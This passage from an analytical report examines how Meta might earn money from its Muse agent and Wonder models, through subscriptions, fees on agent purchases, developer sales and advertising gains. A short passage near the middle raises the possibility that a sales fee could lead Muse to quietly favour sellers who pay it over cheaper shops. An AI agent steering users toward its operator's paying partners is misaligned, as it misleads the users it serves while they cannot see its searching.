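Meta does not put a number on any of these allowances. It says Premium includes "expanded" AI use, but not how many more videos that allows than Core. This gives customers less information than Muse Code's range of prompts or the Muse app's reported token limits.

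None of the six descriptions mentions Wonder, Muse Code or the paid Muse app. Premium is the easiest to mistake for a Muse subscription because Meta describes it as "expanded access to advanced AI features" across its apps, but the features Meta lists are for making and editing images and videos. A Premium subscriber who wants the Muse agent to do more work each week would therefore probably have to pay another $20 or $100 for a Muse app plan. Meta does not name the models behind Premium's features, so Wonder could be running one of them, but the plan does not let customers choose it.

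Much of what businesses buy with Meta One has little to do with AI. Essential includes a verified badge, protection against impersonators and 3 terabytes of storage. Max includes 30 terabytes, unlimited chats with human support staff and the ability to give up to 30 other people access to an Instagram account. A business might pay hundreds of dollars a month mainly to reach a person when someone hijacks its account. If Meta published its revenue from Meta One, the figure would overstate what customers were paying for AI.

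The subscriptions give Meta practice in charging people who have always used its apps for free, and subscribers may be easier to persuade to buy a second plan. But separate plans for social features, errands and programming could put people off. Meta has not announced a bundle, but it could later add Muse to Premium, much as Anthropic includes several tools in one Claude plan.

### What a million app subscribers would bring in

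Suppose that 900,000 people pay $20 a month for the Muse app and 100,000 pay $100. The annual revenue in dollars would be

12 × (900,000 × 20 + 100,000 × 100) = 336,000,000.

The average subscriber would pay $28 a month, or $336 a year. The table uses the same mix of plans for other numbers of subscribers. The comparison figures are advertising revenue of about $252 billion a year, which is four times the third-quarter total, and capital spending of $140 billion, the middle of Meta's forecast for 2026.

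| App subscribers | Revenue per year | Share of advertising revenue | Share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $67 million | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 1 million | $336 million | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| 10 million | $3.4 billion | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 75 million | $25.2 billion | 10% | 18% |

These figures are before costs. If every customer subscribed through an app store that kept 30%, Meta would receive $235 million a year from the million subscribers, or $19.60 a month from each. It would lose money on the plans if computing for the average subscriber cost more than that. Wang said only that subscriptions help cover the cost of serving heavy users.

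The comparison with capital spending makes subscriptions look too small, because servers and buildings last several years and also support Facebook and Instagram. If Meta spread the $140 billion over five years, subscriptions would have to bring in $28 billion a year to match it, which would take 83 million subscribers. That is about 2% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day, and more than eight times the number who had set up a free Muse account by October.

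Smart glasses might help Meta find more subscribers. Zuckerberg said that Muse would come to the glasses in November, and that Meta doesn't price them to make a large profit on the hardware. He expects more buyers to pay for software. Meta expects Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses, to lose about $15 billion in 2027. Covering that loss would take about 45 million subscribers paying $336 a year.

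### Fees on what the agent buys

Muse carried no advertising at launch, but Wang told Axios in September that Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Six weeks later, Zuckerberg told analysts about the planned fee on sales, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The business will pay the fee, not the person who asked for the purchase.

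Shopping was already the most common use of Muse. The average purchase was more than $200, though this includes travel, which probably raises it a good deal. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits because people were buying more than either company had expected.

The size of the fee is unconfirmed. At a hypothetical 5%, Meta would earn $10 on a $200 purchase, so two such purchases a month would bring in as much as a Power subscription. Eastmoney reported that more than a quarter of Muse users had done something related to shopping. If 2.5 million people each bought one $200 item a month, Meta would collect $300 million a year, nearly as much as from the million subscribers. But some of the users Eastmoney counted may only have compared prices, and the first users of a new agent are probably more willing than most to let it spend their money.

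Zuckerberg said that Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and that Muse would reach "an even higher level over time". Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, took this to mean that the agent would bring in more per user than the apps do. To earn an average of $300 a year per user from a 5% fee, Meta would need $6,000 of purchases per user, or 30 orders of $200. If only a quarter of users shopped, each would have to place 120 such orders a year. Fees alone seem unlikely to reach that level unless people let the agent handle most of their routine spending, including groceries and travel.

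The target would be easier to reach if it includes advertising. In the Chinese translation, Zuckerberg adds that the per-user figure covers revenue from Muse users across all of Meta's apps. The translation is partly machine-made, so he may not have meant the forecast that way. If he did, advertising revenue from a Muse user's time on Instagram would count towards the total even if that user bought nothing through the agent.

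Some of the fees would also replace money that Meta already earns. A shoe shop that advertises on Instagram might spend less there if Muse began sending it customers. The shop might well prefer a fee, because it would pay only after a sale, whereas it can pay for an advertisement that sells nothing. Meta gains overall only if Muse brings in purchases that people would otherwise have made elsewhere, or if businesses will pay more for a completed sale than for an advertisement that may lead to one.

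Businesses have reason to hesitate, because a customer who sends Muse to buy shoes may never see the shop's website, its other products or its loyalty scheme. Osmonbekov notes that Meta would gain more influence over which sellers people discover. The fee could also give Meta a reason to favour sellers who pay it, even when another shop is cheaper. Users would have trouble detecting this because Muse does the searching. An agent without advertisements can still be commercially biased, so it matters whether Meta tells users when it earns a fee and whether the fee affects what Muse recommends.

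Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told analysts that adoption "will likely be uneven" among businesses that want to keep their direct relationships with customers. She expects more to join once it is clear that agents can operate safely. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and other partners on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a business's agent. Muse currently has to use many websites as a person would. A direct exchange would take fewer steps and would lower both Meta's computing costs and the risk of a mistaken order.

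### Sales to developers and companies

Zuckerberg pointed out on the call that training a model is a large fixed cost. Once Meta has paid it, each additional customer costs only the computing for that customer's requests. He therefore wants to sell as much high-margin use of the models as possible, through the Model API, Muse Code and a new business platform under CJ Desai. He considers it an advantage that Meta can use the same machines for any of these businesses or for its own apps.

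Developers would have to buy a lot of Wonder usage to affect Meta's results. The 20-step agent task described earlier costs $1.60 at launch rates, so Meta would need to sell 625 million such tasks to bring in $1 billion, about what it earns from advertising in a day and a half. Large companies run agents on that scale, but they can compare prices, and several rival models did similar work for less in independent tests.

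A subscription to Muse for companies could be easier to sell than tokens. Many small businesses already advertise on Facebook and answer customers on WhatsApp, so Meta can offer them the agent in apps they already use. Meta already sells them automated replies through Meta One. A bakery owner who would never build software with an API might pay for an agent that takes cake orders. The price of Muse for companies is unconfirmed.

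In addition to subscription revenue, Meta gets training data from programmers who subscribe to Muse Code, unless they turn off the setting that allows this.

### Returns through advertising and lower costs

The models could be worth more to Meta inside its advertising business than as products. A 1% rise in advertising revenue would add about $2.5 billion a year, the same amount that 7.5 million app subscribers would bring in. Meta also wouldn't need new customers or have to give an app store a share of the revenue.

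Small improvements of this kind are common at Meta. In the third quarter it showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each one on average. Li attributed the higher price to better advertising results and a stronger economy. She also said a change to how Instagram chooses relevant short videos had raised the time people spent watching them by more than 4%. More viewing time gives Meta more places to put advertisements.

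Wonder cannot have caused those gains, because Meta released it after the quarter ended. But Zuckerberg said Meta had begun testing whether Wonder could improve the company's recommendation and advertising systems on its own. In such a test, a model might propose a change to the program that ranks advertisements, write the code, try it on a small share of users and keep it if the results improve. Engineers already work this way, but a model that could run many more trials might find improvements they had no time to look for. Meta has not published results from these tests, so the size of the return is unknown.

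Muse could also help advertising more directly. Zuckerberg said people would be able to connect the agent to Meta's other services to make content and advertisements more personal. Someone who asks Muse to plan a new kitchen reveals more about what they intend to buy than someone who pauses over a picture of one. At launch, Meta said it did not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, so connecting them presumably requires the user's permission. If many users agreed, the free version of Muse could earn money without showing advertisements in the app.

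The new models have also helped Meta's free products. Zuckerberg said the time each person spends with the Meta AI assistant has doubled since Meta began releasing the models in April.

Meta may also save money by using Wonder internally. Li listed tokens bought from other AI companies among the reasons Meta's expenses had risen. When Meta's staff use Wonder for a job they now give to a rival's model, Meta avoids paying the rival's profit margin. It still pays for the computing, and a weaker model that needs more attempts could cancel out the saving.

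### Signs of uptake

The more than 10 million Muse accounts that Veiga reported include free users. The number of paying subscribers is unconfirmed for the Muse app, Muse Code and Meta One, so the one million subscribers in the calculation above is an assumption. It would mean that about one in ten Muse account holders paid, even though Meta expects most of them not to need a subscription.

About a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it on any given day, which would be at least 2.5 million people. That figure is better evidence of interest than the total number of accounts. Daily users are also the most likely to reach the free limit.

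Zuckerberg said that Muse had started at more than twice the level of Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Osmonbekov puts this remark directly after the account total, which suggests that it refers to accounts, but in Eastmoney's translation it refers to how many people kept using the product. Eastmoney's version makes more sense, since Threads passed 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch in 2023.

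In the same translation, Zuckerberg says that Wonder had improved Muse's answers, and that people used the app more and were more likely to keep it. If the translation is accurate, at least some app users already had Wonder by 21 October. It is unconfirmed whether those users were subscribers, who were supposed to get Wonder first.

There is much less evidence about Muse Code. As of 12 October, Amplifying had found 568 public GitHub commits that credited it. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, and some programming agents add their names to commits they help write. In a sample of 100 recent commits, 83 came from a single project, so one programmer could account for most of the visible activity. Three of the 100 also credited Claude.

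The count had fallen to three commits in the week ending 22 November, 70% fewer than the week before, but with numbers this small, one person's absence could explain the drop. The count may also miss much of the tool's use, because the search finds only public work that carries the credit, and it is not known whether Muse Code adds one by default. Companies keep most of their code private, and many programmers remove such credits. The main count dates from the day Meta released Wonder, which is too early to show whether the new models attracted customers.

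### Why investors disagree

In *Meta Earnings*, written for the investment research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) considers the growth in advertising and the adoption of Muse to be early signs that Meta's AI plan is working. Advertising pays for the computing that Muse needs while Meta looks for a way to earn money from it. Investors seem to have agreed at first, since Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, according to Gerut.

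Investors had been much less positive in July, when Meta's shares fell by as much as 10% even though revenue had beaten expectations (Patton, 2026, *Investors Are Getting Fed Up with Meta's Pricey AI Bet*). Capital spending rose from $31 billion in that quarter to nearly $35 billion in the next, so Meta did not win investors back by spending less. The difference was that by October it had a popular consumer product to show them, although most of the product's users paid nothing.

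Melissa Otto, who heads Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, wrote shortly before the October results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would produce returns for shareholders. Analysts' forecasts for Meta's capital spending in 2026 had risen by more than $14 billion since April. That increase equals the yearly fees of about 42 million app subscribers. Osmonbekov says Muse is expensive to run, so a larger audience could increase Meta's losses before it increases profits.

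Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the cost of serving each user will fall. If Meta achieves the tenfold gain in computing efficiency that Zuckerberg expects within a year, a user who costs $10 a month to serve would cost $1, and a modest fee on one purchase could cover that. But if people respond by giving the agent ten times as much work, the cost per user would not change. Zuckerberg thinks Muse could become highly profitable within several years. The sceptics' case is stronger for the near term, because Meta has already committed the money and has not yet reported significant revenue from Muse. According to Eastmoney's summary of the analysts' questions, AI products may start adding to revenue in 2027, but selling them on a large scale will take longer.
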